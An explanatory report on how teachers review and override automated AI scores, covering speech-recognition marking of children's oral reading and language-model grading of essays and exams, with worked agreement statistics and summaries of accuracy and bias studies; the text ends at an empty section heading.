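# Teacher oversight of AI assessment tools: reviewing automated scores and controlling student feedback

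## What the tools do and where the teacher decides

Automated assessment tools are programs that mark school work. Some identify the words a child misread in a recording of the child reading aloud. Others mark essays, short answers and exam scripts, and many also draft a comment or suggest what the student should study next. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces machine marking to the test-scoring machines that IBM introduced in the 1940s. For decades, machines marked mainly multiple-choice questions. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a single teacher can now use a machine to mark open-ended writing too.

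Few teachers graded with AI in the fall of 2024. *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?* (Schwartz, 2025) reported a survey in which about a third of teachers used AI tools, and of those, 13% used them to grade low-stakes work and 3% to grade high-stakes work. By contrast, software alone scored about 90% of student essays on New Jersey's 2025 state tests, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*.

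The usual safeguard in classrooms is that a teacher reviews the automated score (the mark, right/wrong judgement or level that the software gives) and can override it, or replace it. This may make the results more accurate and the feedback more useful, or it may change very little except to make a person responsible for whatever the software produced. The effect depends a good deal on what the teacher can see and change, and when.

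### A recorded reading passage

A seven-year-old reads a short passage aloud into a laptop. The exercise measures oral reading fluency, which Amira Learning, an American reading software company, defines as reading accurately, at an appropriate rate and with expression. The standard measure is words correct per minute. In a sample report in Literably's *Understanding the Graded ORF Assessment*, a child read 54 words in a minute, 51 of them correctly, which gives a rate of 51 words correct per minute and an accuracy of 94%. The report separately lists three other words that the child misread and then corrected unprompted.

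To produce such figures, the software has to mark each word right or wrong. Automatic speech recognition transcribes the recording, and the program then compares the transcript with the printed passage. Speech verification, a narrower technique, takes one expected word at a time and estimates whether the child said it. With either technique, all later results are calculated or inferred from these word-by-word marks.

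Teachers also have the most control at this level. Microsoft's *Getting started with Reading Progress in Teams* describes a feature called Auto-detect, which marks likely errors on the passage and sorts them into omissions, insertions, mispronunciations, repetitions and self-corrections. The teacher can play the recording and change the marking of any word, and the totals recalculate. The teacher can also set beforehand how strictly the software treats pronunciation. Microsoft warns that detection may not recognise accents and dialects well, and the measured errors on children's speech support that warning. Before returning the work, the teacher decides whether the child gets the full figures, only the colour-coded mistakes or some selection.

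An overall score can be misleading even when the tool judges every word correctly. The timer keeps running while a child hesitates, so a long pause lowers the reading rate. EPS Learning's *What do I do if a student's scores seem off?* advises teachers to listen to the recording first, then keep the result, rescore it or have the child read again. It recommends a new reading if a pause lasts more than 15 seconds.

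A teacher can check a single word by ear in a few seconds, but results further removed from the recording are harder to check. The *New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess & Amira Evaluar User Manual* (2026), which covers Amira Learning's assessment in New Mexico schools, describes a grid in which each box represents one reading skill, coloured red for not developed, yellow for developing, green for likely mastered or grey for unknown. Teachers use the grid to form small groups and plan lessons. A separate report labels a child "At Risk" of reading difficulties, possibly including dyslexia, if the indicator score is 30 or more. The teacher can see how many observations and errors lie behind a coloured box, and can open a transcript and recording of each passage. But the colour comes from a statistical model that pools all of the child's sessions, so the teacher can't tell whether it is right by replaying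 one passage. Checking a recommendation also takes other knowledge of the child.

### An essay

The secondary student's essay goes through similar stages, with a rubric (a list of marking criteria and levels) in place of the printed passage. The software assigns a level on each criterion, adds the levels into a total and drafts a comment. The review screen in Wayground, a classroom quiz and assignment platform, shows the teacher a drafted score such as 45/100, a tier such as "Needs immediate support", an AI summary of the work and the score on each criterion. The teacher accepts the grade with one button and opens the essay with another, so a teacher can approve a mark without reading the work.

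Products differ in how much of this they automate. Google's *Educators can now get help drafting personalized guidance on written assignments* (2026) announced a feature that drafts only the comment, which the teacher edits before sharing. Writable, a digital writing platform, offers both comments and scores. According to its *How do I manage AI controls in my district?*, a teacher must review every comment before it goes out and finalise every grade. McGraw Hill's *Writing Assignment* describes a beta version of automatic scoring in which instructors can change how much each part of the rubric counts but cannot reword it, because the scoring depends on the wording.

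Teachers have more to work with when the software judges an essay in small parts than when it gives only a total score. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) followed teaching assistants on a large undergraduate course who used FeedbackWriter, a tool that proposed a judgement on each rubric item and suggested comments. Over 703 essays, the assistants evaluated 24,853 items, about 35 per essay, and reversed the software's judgement on 2.83 items per essay, or roughly 8%. They adopted 3,141 of its suggested comments, which made up about half of the feedback they gave. The number of reversals does not show how many were correct.

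Scores and comments can also conflict. In the pilot that Tian and colleagues ran with 19 teachers in Washington state, an English teacher's students asked why the feedback was so positive when the score was low. A teacher who corrects only the score does not solve that problem. Accuracy aside, feedback also shows students that the teacher paid attention and gave up time, as Victor Lee of Stanford University observed in remarks reported by Peetz Stephens (2026) in *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*.

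### Three arrangements for human checking

Under *review before release*, no score or comment reaches a student until a teacher has approved it. Reading Progress and Writable both work this way. The teacher has to check every piece of work, and American secondary teachers may have more than 150 students. At three minutes an essay, one assignment for 150 students takes seven and a half hours. This can still save time. Schwartz describes a Missouri middle-school teacher who looks over every AI comment before passing it on and spends about half as long on feedback as before. Students wait longer than they would for an instant result, and any mistake the teacher approves still reaches them.

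The weak point is therefore how closely teachers review the AI's output. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, examined 1,349 AI-written comments that 117 teachers could edit. About half of the teachers never changed one, and only about a tenth edited more than two-thirds of theirs. A vendor, Agilix Labs, similarly reported in *BusyBee Reaches 3 Million K-12 Submissions as AI Grading Expands* (2026) that teachers now approve 63% of its tool's suggested grades without edits, up from 48% at launch. The company presented the rise as growing trust, but either better suggestions or less careful reading would produce it.

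*Release first with later correction* reverses the order. The result goes into use, and a teacher changes it afterwards if something looks wrong. Amira Learning's assessment scores a child's reading and publishes the reports within minutes, without "human intervention". Where the software cannot score a recording precisely, the company's own staff review it, and the result may take up to 72 hours. The teacher spends almost no time on results unless somebody questions them, and then listens to the recording and rescores it. Amira Learning's *Rescoring Passages in Amira for Students with Articulation Challenges* recommends this for children whose speech the software misjudges. The company also uses these corrections in periodic retraining, but the software does not learn an individual child's speech between corrections, so the same child may need the same correction again.

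This means a wrong score can put a seven-year-old in the wrong reading group, or reach a parent in a report, before any teacher has played the recording. Teachers correct a score only if they suspect it is wrong, so they have no reason to listen when a wrong score looks plausible. Students do get feedback sooner, which is a real benefit for practice work. An English teacher in the Washington pilot normally took two to three weeks to grade writing, and by then a class has usually moved on.

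Many essay tools let the teacher choose between sending automated results straight to students and holding them for review, or mix the two. McGraw Hill lets instructors show students their score when they hand in the work or hold it until the instructor releases it, and recommends holding it for first-time users. When instructors grade by hand, however, students still get the automated feedback on each attempt. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes a similar division in a secondary-school pilot, where teachers could give students instant AI feedback but keep the final grade for themselves. A school that wants teachers to review everything therefore has to ask about comments and scores separately.

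The remaining arrangement uses *audit samples only*. People score a random selection of the work to estimate how often the software is wrong, and the rest is released with the software's scores unreviewed. Large testing programmes favour this because full human scoring takes a lot of labour. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, when the software took over most of the initial scoring. States often combine the audit with targeted checks. The Texas Education Agency, for example, sends at least 25% of responses to human scorers. Its technical report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, distinguishes a random sample from responses sent because the software had low confidence in its score.

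Auditing a sample of scores is better for checking average accuracy than for catching errors in individual students' scores. In 2025 a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the Massachusetts state test, although people were also scoring 10% of the essays. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) describes how a teacher in Lowell noticed that some preliminary scores did not fit the students' essays. An administrator changed one of them from zero to six out of seven. If the 10% was a random sample, it should have included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays among its 75,000. Errors in fewer than two essays per thousand are easy to miss among the ordinary disagreements between markers.

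Getting a score changed can be costly too. The Dallas school district asked Texas to rescore 4,600 tests in 2024, and about 44% came back higher. The district chose which tests to send, so this is not the software's general error rate. It also limited the number because it paid $50 for every test whose score did not rise.

### Measuring agreement and error

Researchers usually evaluate a score by comparing it with a trained person's judgement. Trained people also disagree with each other, so that judgement is a reference point and may not be correct. As an example with invented counts, suppose the seven-year-old reads a 200-word passage in two minutes, and a careful listener and the software each judge every word.

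| | Listener: misread | Listener: read correctly | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software: misread | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Software: read correctly | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The 18 words are *false alarms*, which the child read correctly and the software marked as wrong. The 8 are *missed errors*, which the child misread and the software marked as correct. *Percentage agreement* is the share of words on which the two judgements match, here (12 + 162) / 200, or 87%. A program that marked every word as correct, without processing the recording, would score 90%.

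*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The software marks 15% of words as misread and the listener 10%, so by chance they would agree on 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 78% of words. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, or (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.41. The do-nothing program gets zero. So a percentage such as the 96% agreement with human experts that Amira Learning gives for its software is hard to interpret without knowing how many words the children misread.

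*Sensitivity* is the share of real errors that the software flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of correctly read words that it does not flag, here 162 of 180, or 90%. (Some studies count a correct word as the thing to detect, which swaps the two.) The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged words that really are errors, is more practical for a teacher looking at a highlighted passage. Here it is 12 of 30, or 40%. The *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged words that really are correct, is 162 of 170, or 95%. Both predictive values depend on how many errors the child makes. If a stronger reader misread only 4 of the 200 words, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 22 flags, and only about two would be real errors.

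Total scores can hide many of the software's misjudgments. Over two minutes, the listener counts 180 correct words and the software counts 170, which gives 90 and 85 words correct per minute. These rates differ by five, although the software misjudged 26 words, because missed errors and false alarms partly cancel out.

Essay marks need other measures because a mark can be nearly right. *Quadratic weighted kappa* is the most common in studies of language models, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). It is one minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the amount expected by chance. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) gives the weight for a disagreement between levels u and v as (u − v)² / (L − 1)², where L is the number of levels. On a five-level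 rubric, a one-level difference has a weight of 1/16 and a four-level difference has a weight of 1.

*Correlation* measures only whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. If a teacher gives five essays 8, 11, 13, 16 and 18 out of 20, and the software gives them 5, 8, 10, 13 and 15, the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet the software is three marks harsher on every essay, and with a pass mark of 10 it fails the second student, whom the teacher passed. The gap lowers quadratic weighted kappa, but only to 0.74, which many readers would consider good. The *average bias*, which is the mean of the software's mark minus the teacher's, shows the problem clearly at −3. To compare tests with different scales, researchers divide the difference between the averages by the spread of the marks. The result is the *standardized mean difference*, which is about −0.85 in this example. *Automated Essay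 Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) uses it to gauge bias, including bias against particular groups of students.

Harmsen, van Hout and colleagues (2025), in *Can ASR generate valid measures of child reading fluency?*, computed 15 measures of phrasing, smoothness and pacing from recordings of 131 Dutch children, once with speech recognition and once from human transcripts. For twelve of the measures, the two versions correlated strongly. This is good evidence that the software can rank readers in roughly the right order, but weaker evidence that a fixed cut-off would pick out the same children as the human transcripts.

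The same four cells can describe a teacher who checks automated scores. Sensitivity is the share of wrong scores that the teacher changes, and a false alarm is a right score that the teacher makes worse. An approval rate like BusyBee's cannot fill in that table because it counts every score that teachers accepted, whether it was right or wrong.

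## Errors to expect when software scores children's speech

Researchers who compared reading tools with human listeners mostly found that the tools marked correct answers wrong more often than they missed errors. On some tasks, more than half of the answers marked wrong were right. The balance between the two kinds of error depends on the child's speech, the recording, the task and the threshold chosen for marking an answer wrong.

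### From a recording to a mark

Suppose a tablet shows the word "rain" and records a child reading it aloud. The software removes the silence, divides the rest of the recording into slices of perhaps a fiftieth of a second, and describes each slice with numbers called acoustic features, which measure how much energy the voice has at different frequencies. A neural network trained on many hours of speech turns those numbers into probabilities for different speech sounds. For example, a slice might be very likely an "r" and less likely a "w".

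Speech verification then measures how well these probabilities fit the sounds of the expected word and gives a confidence score, often from 0 to 100. The score becomes a mark only when someone sets a threshold. If the child's "rain" scores 64, it is marked right with a threshold of 60 and wrong with one of 70.

Automatic speech recognition looks for the most likely sequence of words in the recording, and the software then compares this transcript with the printed text. The Dutch reading tool described in *Making Wrongs Wright*, a doctoral thesis by van der Velde (2026), counts a printed word as correct only if it is aligned with exactly the same word in the transcript.

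Many recognisers also use knowledge of which words usually occur together. This helps with mumbled speech, but it can hide mistakes in a reading test. If a child reads "the girl rode her house", the recogniser may transcribe the more likely sentence, "the girl rode her horse". Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts*, measured the effect with Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, on recordings of 71 Dutch children. Whisper's word error rate was only 9.4%, but it detected just 31% of the children's reading mistakes, which included repeated and broken-off words as well as wrong ones.

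The researchers then gave Whisper a sample text full of reading mistakes, to make it more likely to transcribe what the children actually said. A language model compared the new transcript with the printed text and with the output of a second recogniser. Together these steps were a large improvement, but they still found only 70% of the mistakes. Of the mistakes they reported, 76% were real.

Verification avoids part of this problem because it scores every expected word, however unlikely it is that the child said it. But SoapBox Labs' *Understanding Verification*, the documentation for a speech product designed for children, allows the score to be interpreted as either the likelihood that the word occurs in the recording or a measure of how well the child pronounced it. A child who says "wain" for "rain" may have read the word correctly but mispronounced it, so a low score does not prove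 a reading error.

### Why children's speech causes errors

Most speech recognisers were trained mainly on adult speech. Children have higher voices, speak less steadily and are still learning to form some sounds, so their speech does not match adult patterns well. Further training on children's recordings reduces errors. Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues (2026), in *KIRA*, adapted two models for a reading screener and cut the error rate from 13.9% to 8.8% for words and from 41.7% to 23.0% for individual speech sounds. The results for speech sounds are harder to interpret because a program derived the reference sounds from written transcripts and no expert labelled them by ear. The developers have not yet tested the screener in classrooms.

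A high or unsteady voice rarely troubles a human listener, so playing the recording should settle most errors it causes. Errors caused by immature articulation are harder to settle. A human assessor would normally accept "wain" from a young child who is trying to say "rain", while the software may reject it because the first sound doesn't match. A stranger can't always tell from one recording whether the child misread the word or cannot yet say "r". The child's teacher usually can, having heard the same substitution in conversation, and can rescore the passage.

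Beginning readers also hesitate, repeat themselves and sound words out. In an American study of children from kindergarten to second grade reading single words, more than a fifth did at least one of these things, whispered part of a word or drew out its first sound. Software designed for one fluent attempt may count "r-ai-n, rain" as a mistake or as several extra words. Dong and colleagues handle this by also searching for the cleanest continuous stretch that matches the target, so "buh-buh-bear" can count as "bear". Self-corrections and sounding out are among the easiest errors for a teacher to resolve by ear, if the school has decided whether the final attempt counts.

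Dialect causes errors that are just as audible but more open to dispute. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a research review, reports that studies consistently find higher word error rates for speakers of African American English. One cause is that speakers often drop a consonant from a group at the end of a word, such as the "d" in "cold". *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of four ethnic dialects in the Pacific Northwest in which this feature was the most frequent cause of such errors. If a child always says "cold" without the "d", reading it aloud that way is not a misreading.

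Noise at school can also cause errors. Van der Velde's assistants tested children in quiet rooms with headset microphones, and still noted a parent arguing in the hallway and a class singing next door. In *Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the best all-round model had a word error rate of 5.5% on quiet recordings of Dutch children and 70% on noisy recordings of children who were still learning to read. Noise may not explain the whole gap, because the second group also made more broken and spelled-out attempts, most of its recordings were of single words, and the model had trained on recordings from the quiet collection.

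The same experiment shows that software can be reliable when it accepts a reading but unreliable when it rejects one. The researchers accepted a recording as correctly read if the model's transcript matched the printed word or sentence exactly. In the full noisy collection, the model accepted 424 recordings, of which 421 were correct. But the children had read 1,280 recordings correctly, so the model recognised only a third of the good readings. The method works for the researchers' purpose, which was to save human transcribers' time. But a reading tool that treated every recording it did not accept as an error would have wrongly failed 859 correct readings.

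Playback helps with noise only if the word is still audible. If a slammed door covers the word, the teacher can't score it either, and the child has to read again. A sensible tool leaves such a word unscored. In passage reading, Dong and colleagues' screener excludes a word when the software detects some, but fewer than 60%, of its expected sounds, so that a gap in the audio isn't counted as a reading error.

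Missed errors such as "house" for "horse" are easy to hear, but nothing prompts a teacher to play a word marked as correct.

### A test with 429 kindergartners

The most detailed comparison of speech verification with human scoring in early reading tests appeared in February 2026. American researchers studied 429 kindergartners in 20 schools across three states. Each child sat about 18 inches from an iPad, and a trained assessor marked the spoken answers while SoapBox Labs' software recorded and scored them. The children put together words they heard in pieces (blending), named pictures (vocabulary), and read single printed words (word reading).

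The researchers converted the confidence scores into right and wrong marks at thresholds of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. These are the results at 50, the most lenient.

| | Blending | Vocabulary | Word reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct according to the assessor | 66% | 62% | 79% |
| Correct according to the software | 23% | 60% | 74% |
| Average kappa per item | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Wrong answers that the software caught | 95% | 86% | 77% |
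| Right answers that the software marked wrong | 74% | 13% | 19% |
| Share of "wrong" marks given to right answers | 57% | 20% | 44% |

The software came close to the assessors on vocabulary but was unusable on blending at every threshold tested. Even at the most lenient threshold, it rejected about three-quarters of the right answers. Children doing this task pause and repeat sounds as they work out the word, which may explain part of the failure. Developers may be able to fix this, since an earlier American project trained its blending software to expect pauses, repetitions and accents, and its scores became comparable to human ones.

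The article defines "sensitivity" as the share of right answers that the software accepts, but its published figures fit only the opposite definition, the share of wrong answers that the software rejects. In the blending totals, sensitivity was 0.95 and specificity was 0.26. Under the article's definition, the software would have accepted 95% of the 66% of answers that were right and 74% of the 34% that were wrong, or about 88% of all answers. It accepted 23%. Under the opposite definition, the same figures give about 19%, which is close. The table above and everything below use the opposite definition.

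Agreement also varied widely between words, which the averages don't show. In word reading at threshold 50, kappa was 1.00 for "after" and "idea", 0.05 for "has" and 0.01 for "that". Even in vocabulary, where agreement was generally good, kappa for "ladder" was only 0.16. A single accuracy figure for a product is therefore little help in judging whether a particular highlighted word is likely to be an error.

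### Raising the threshold

Consider a class of 30 children who each read 32 words, or 960 words in all. At the study's average rate, the children read about 758 correctly and misread about 202. With a threshold of 50, the software catches about 155 of the misread words and misses 47. It also marks 144 correctly read words as wrong. The teacher sees about 300 words marked wrong, and nearly half of them were right. (The study's pooled answers give the slightly lower 44% in the table, because the children attempted some words more often than others.)

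The software agrees with the assessor on about 80% of words and finds three-quarters of the errors. A program that accepted every word as correct would agree with the assessor on only one percentage point fewer words.

A higher threshold demands a closer match before a word counts as correct. For the same class, the study's error rates give these results:

| Threshold | Words marked wrong | Of these, read correctly | Misread words missed |
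|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 300 | 144 | 47 |
| 60 | 340 | 174 | 36 |
| 70 | 398 | 220 | 24 |
| 80 | 451 | 265 | 16 |
| 90 | 560 | 364 | 6 |

Each increase in the setting catches more misread words but adds more false alarms than the last. Going from 50 to 60 catches about 10 more misread words and adds 30 false alarms, while going from 80 to 90 also catches about 10 more but adds nearly 100. At 90, the software misses almost no misread words, but it marks more than half of all words as wrong, even though the class read four out of five correctly.

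No threshold is right for every purpose. If the software's marks go straight into a child's score, a high threshold makes competent readers look weak. If a teacher replays every word marked wrong, false alarms take up time but do less harm to the child, so a higher threshold can make sense up to a point. At ten seconds a word, replaying the 300 words takes 50 minutes, and replaying 560 takes over an hour and a half. Either way, the teacher should know the threshold, because it partly determines how many errors appear on a report.

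The researchers suggested setting a separate threshold for each word. Scores for "after" agreed perfectly with the assessors at a threshold of 50 and poorly at 90, while scores for "light" had a kappa of 0.00 at 50 and 0.78 at 90. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for these settings is weak. The test statistic published for "after" implies that only about 27 children attempted it, so one or two different answers could change the best threshold. A vendor would need far more recordings of each word before relying on its threshold.

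### Results for Black and White children

About 31% of the kindergartners were Black and 47% were White, according to their parents. At threshold 50, the software wrongly rejected 12% of the words that Black children read correctly and 15% of those that White children read correctly. The two groups' rates on the other two tasks were also nearly equal, so the software did not appear to have particular trouble with Black children's speech at this threshold.

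Yet in word reading, the software was much less trustworthy when it marked Black children's words wrong. About two-thirds of those words were actually right, compared with 42% for White children. This happened because the Black children in this sample made far fewer errors. Assessors marked 92% of their words correct, compared with 78% for White children.

The White children misread about 220 of every 1,000 words. The software marks 158 of these as wrong, along with 117 words that were read correctly, so 43% of its "wrong" marks are false alarms. The Black children misread about 80 of every 1,000 words. The software marks 54 of these as wrong, along with 110 words that were read correctly, so 67% of its marks are false alarms. The second group has slightly fewer false alarms, but they make up a larger share of the marks because there are far fewer real errors. A teacher who has learned from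 weaker readers that a highlighted word is usually an error will therefore trust the tool too much when reviewing a strong reader's results.

The pattern reversed in the other two tasks. Assessors marked Black children's answers correct less often than White children's, 59% versus 74% in blending and 53% versus 69% in vocabulary. Black children's answers contained more real errors, and when the software marked an answer wrong, it was more often correct for Black children than for White children.

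The gap between the two groups was smaller in the software's scores than in the assessors'. In blending, it was 2 percentage points in the software's scores and 15 in the assessors'. Software error alone would produce roughly this narrowing. If the software's error rates are the same for both groups, the gap in its scores equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For blending that is 15 × (0.95 + 0.26 − 1), or about 3 points. For vocabulary the formula gives 12 points, and the software's gap was 11. The researchers saw the narrower gap as a possible sign of implicit bias in human scoring, and other research gives reason to take that seriously. But bias against Black children would not explain why the assessors gave them the higher scores in word reading, and by a wider margin than the software did.

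The study does not settle how dialect affects the scores. The researchers recorded children's race but not whether they spoke African American English, and they judged the software only by its agreement with the assessors. If an assessor and the software both rejected a dialect pronunciation, that counted as a success. The results for Black children's word reading are also imprecise. At threshold 50, their kappa was 0.39, with a plausible range from 0.21 to 0.57, which includes the 0.52 found for White children. The gap between the two groups was wider and statistically significant at thresholds of 80 and 90.

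### From single words to whole passages

In an evaluation first published in 2025, van der Velde found a similar excess of false alarms in another language and with a different technique. The tool used a version of Whisper to score 653 Dutch children, mostly aged seven and eight, as they read word lists and short passages. For the word lists, van der Velde compared 16,650 of the software's marks with those that test leaders had made during the session. The software caught 93% of the misread words but accepted only 69% of the correctly read ones. Because the children had misread 13% of the words, only 31% of the words the software marked wrong had actually been misread.

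The software scored passages better. Over 3,156 words, it caught 76% of the misread words and accepted 86% of the correct ones. Of the words it marked wrong, 54% had been misread. This part of the evaluation used only 18 recordings.

The tool's total scores looked much stronger than its marks on individual words. Children who did well on some items reliably did well on others, and their words correct per minute on passages correlated at 0.80 with their level on the standard Dutch passage test. Van der Velde concluded that the scores could inform teaching but advised against immediate use for high-stakes decisions. That seems right, because a tool that is too strict with everyone can still rank children sensibly, but a teacher who uses the report to see which words a child misread would be wrong more often than right on the word lists.

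These errors can be hidden in total scores for particular groups, as an older American study shows. *Accuracy of Speech Recognition in Oral Reading Fluency for Diverse Student Groups* (Nese and Kamata, 2020) compared software with human scoring of about 13,000 recordings by 650 children in grades 2 to 4. Agreement on individual words was lower for students with disabilities, averaging 83% against 90% for other students in second grade, and 90% against 94% in fourth grade. But in words correct per minute, the software scored most groups about three to five words below the human scorers, with no significant extra gap for students with disabilities.

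Nese and Kamata concluded that errors on single words matter less once they are added up over a passage. This holds for group averages but is less reassuring for an individual child, because the differences between software and human scores varied more for students with disabilities. In third grade, the standard deviation of those differences was about 15 words per minute for these students, compared with 11.5 for others. A difference of 15 words per minute on one reading could move a child across a cut-off for extra help. The study also included few students with disabilities, only 11 in third grade.

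After adjustment for disability, word-level agreement was lower for English learners in second and third grade, although the authors reported no difference. The p-values in their table were 0.016 and 0.035, both below the usual 0.05 limit. There was no significant difference in fourth grade, or in words correct per minute in any grade. With 12 to 17 identified English learners per grade, the study can't establish how large the problem is, but it should not be cited as evidence that there is none.

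### Human listeners make errors too

In fairness to automated scoring, the human listeners in these studies are unreliable as well. In van der Velde's evaluation, two trained transcribers agreed with each other on passage words only slightly better than the software agreed with the human marks (0.59 against 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The transcribers' figure comes from just three recordings, but van der Velde also cites colleagues' finding that high-stakes word-reading scores need at least three raters to be sufficiently reliable. The two people who annotated Lathouwers and colleagues' noisy recordings disagreed on about one in twelve.

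Scoring a child's reading live is harder than scoring a recording. When American researchers had assessors rescore one-minute readings from recordings, with headphones and the option to rewind, both the original live scores and the software's proved too low. In second grade the live scores were 21 words per minute below the rescored ones, and the software's were 16 below. In fourth grade the live scores were closer than the software's. On shorter passages that children read to the end, live assessors tended to score too high and the software too low. For a school that now relies on a teacher with a stopwatch, software may be no less accurate on average.

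Teacher review of automated scores is least reliable for dialect. Listeners tend to judge speakers who sound like themselves more favourably, and even language professionals can mistake a dialect feature for a disorder. Few teachers are trained to recognise these features. A teacher who doesn't know that many speakers drop the "d" in "cold" may replay the word, hear no "d" and confirm the software's mistake. Having someone who knows the dialect listen to the recording would be a better check than replaying it again.

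Developers can deal with some of this before any teacher is involved by listing more than one accepted pronunciation. The kindergarten researchers recommended considering this for words such as "feather" and "dancing", whose final sounds some speakers of African American English leave out. But in Dong and colleagues' word-reading task, 165 of the 170 target words have only one accepted pronunciation. The other five are common words, such as "a" and "because", with an alternative for rapid speech. Schools that review these scores therefore need their own rule for pronunciations that are normal in a child's dialect, and every reviewer has to apply it.

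## Errors to expect when software scores written work

Software that marks written work can misjudge a single answer. It can also score a whole class too low or too high, which is often the larger error. In two studies published in November 2026, average automated scores ranged from about 7 points in 100 above the human marks to 48 below.

### From a rubric to a mark

Many newer marking tools use a large language model. The software gives the model the question, the rubric, the student's answer and instructions for the reply, sometimes with a sample answer or some marked examples. The model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on what its training makes probable after all the text so far. It produces the "3" in "3 out of 5" the same way it produces the words of the comment. Because models usually choose among the probable words partly at random, the same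 answer can get a different mark on a second run.

A rubric does not fully determine the mark. If a criterion asks for an "adequate explanation", how much the model accepts depends on its training, its instructions and any examples. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) tested the effect of instructions and examples using 541 essays by American children in grades 3 and 4. When the researchers told GPT-4o to mark as a rater familiar with that age group and gave it five marked essays, its agreement with a human marker, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.46 to 0.72, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.30 to 0.69.

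### A handwritten exam

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that can open files and run programs by itself. Sixty students on a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia agreed to let it mark their 20-mark midterm exam, which they had written by hand in Arabic and English. The exam included multiple-choice questions, written explanations and a drawing task. Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, read the scanned pages and a detailed marking scheme, and marked all 60 papers in about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, had already marked 20 of the papers without seeing any automated scores.

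The two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.97, so they ranked the students in almost the same order, but the software's totals were 0.68 marks higher on average.

The original gap was probably larger, because AlGhamdi compared the two sets of marks and corrected apparent mistakes in both before calculating these figures. The corrections included raising eight human marks to match the software's and overriding seven of the software's marks. Each correction settled a difference of at least half a mark. If they all narrowed the gap, they reduced the average difference by nearly 0.4 marks.

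AlGhamdi also marked a second sample of 15 papers and changed none of those marks. On this sample, the software's marks were 1.18 higher than the human marker's, and 1.37 higher when it marked the same papers again a week later. Its two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.96. Running the software twice would therefore have made it seem reliable, without revealing that it marked higher than the human marker both times.

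### When two-thirds of a mark matters

The exam required 10 marks for a pass, 14 for a B and 17 for an A. Suppose the software adds 0.68 to every total. A student who deserves 12 gets 12.68 and keeps the same grade, but one who deserves 9.5 gets 10.18 and passes instead of failing. Only students less than 0.68 marks below a grade boundary change grade.

In a hypothetical class of 60 whose totals are spread evenly from 6 to 18, there are five students per mark. The three affected ranges together cover about two marks, so about 10 students get a higher grade than they should and the other 50 are unaffected. With a lean of 1.18 marks, as in the second sample, about 18 students would move up a grade.

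Real errors also vary from paper to paper. From the first sample, AlGhamdi estimated that 95% of automated totals would fall between 0.66 marks below the human total and 2.01 above it. (The article's discussion reverses the two limits.) With this tool, an automated total of 11 is therefore an uncertain pass, while a 9 is very probably a fail. A teacher choosing borderline papers to check should include a wider range of totals above each boundary than below it. AlGhamdi's rule flagged any total within two marks of a boundary. The boundaries are so close together that this covered every total from 8 to 19. Mainly because of this rule, 46 of the 60 papers had at least one flag.

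### Projects marked far too low

The second November study found a much larger error in the opposite direction. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models mark 56 student projects from a third-year statistics assignment. Each project included code, an analysis of real data and a short paper. Alexander compared the models' marks with teaching assistants' marks on 22 rubric items worth 100 points.

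| Model | Average difference from teaching assistants | Average size of error | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 41.4 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 41.0 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 27.7 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 22.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 13.9 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 14.0 | 0.46 |

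In the main part of the study, models marked projects written by other models, using a report that showed whether the code ran and the paper compiled. For the student projects, they had no such report and used a slightly modified rubric. Either change could have affected the marks, which makes these numbers hard to apply elsewhere. But all seven models marked the student projects without the report, so its absence alone does not explain why their averages differed by up to 42 points.

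A model's marks could be close to the teaching assistants' on average and still be unreliable. Haiku 4.5 had the smallest average difference from the teaching assistants because marks that were too high partly cancelled out marks that were too low, but its correlation with them was the lowest.

Models that marked harshly did not always penalise serious mistakes either. In a separate test, Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a good project written by a model. Replacing the main result with a wrong one lowered the average mark from 95% to just 92%. Only invented data that the project described as downloaded had a large effect. It cut the average to 14%, but Haiku 4.5 still gave that version 100%.

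### Measuring the lean on local work

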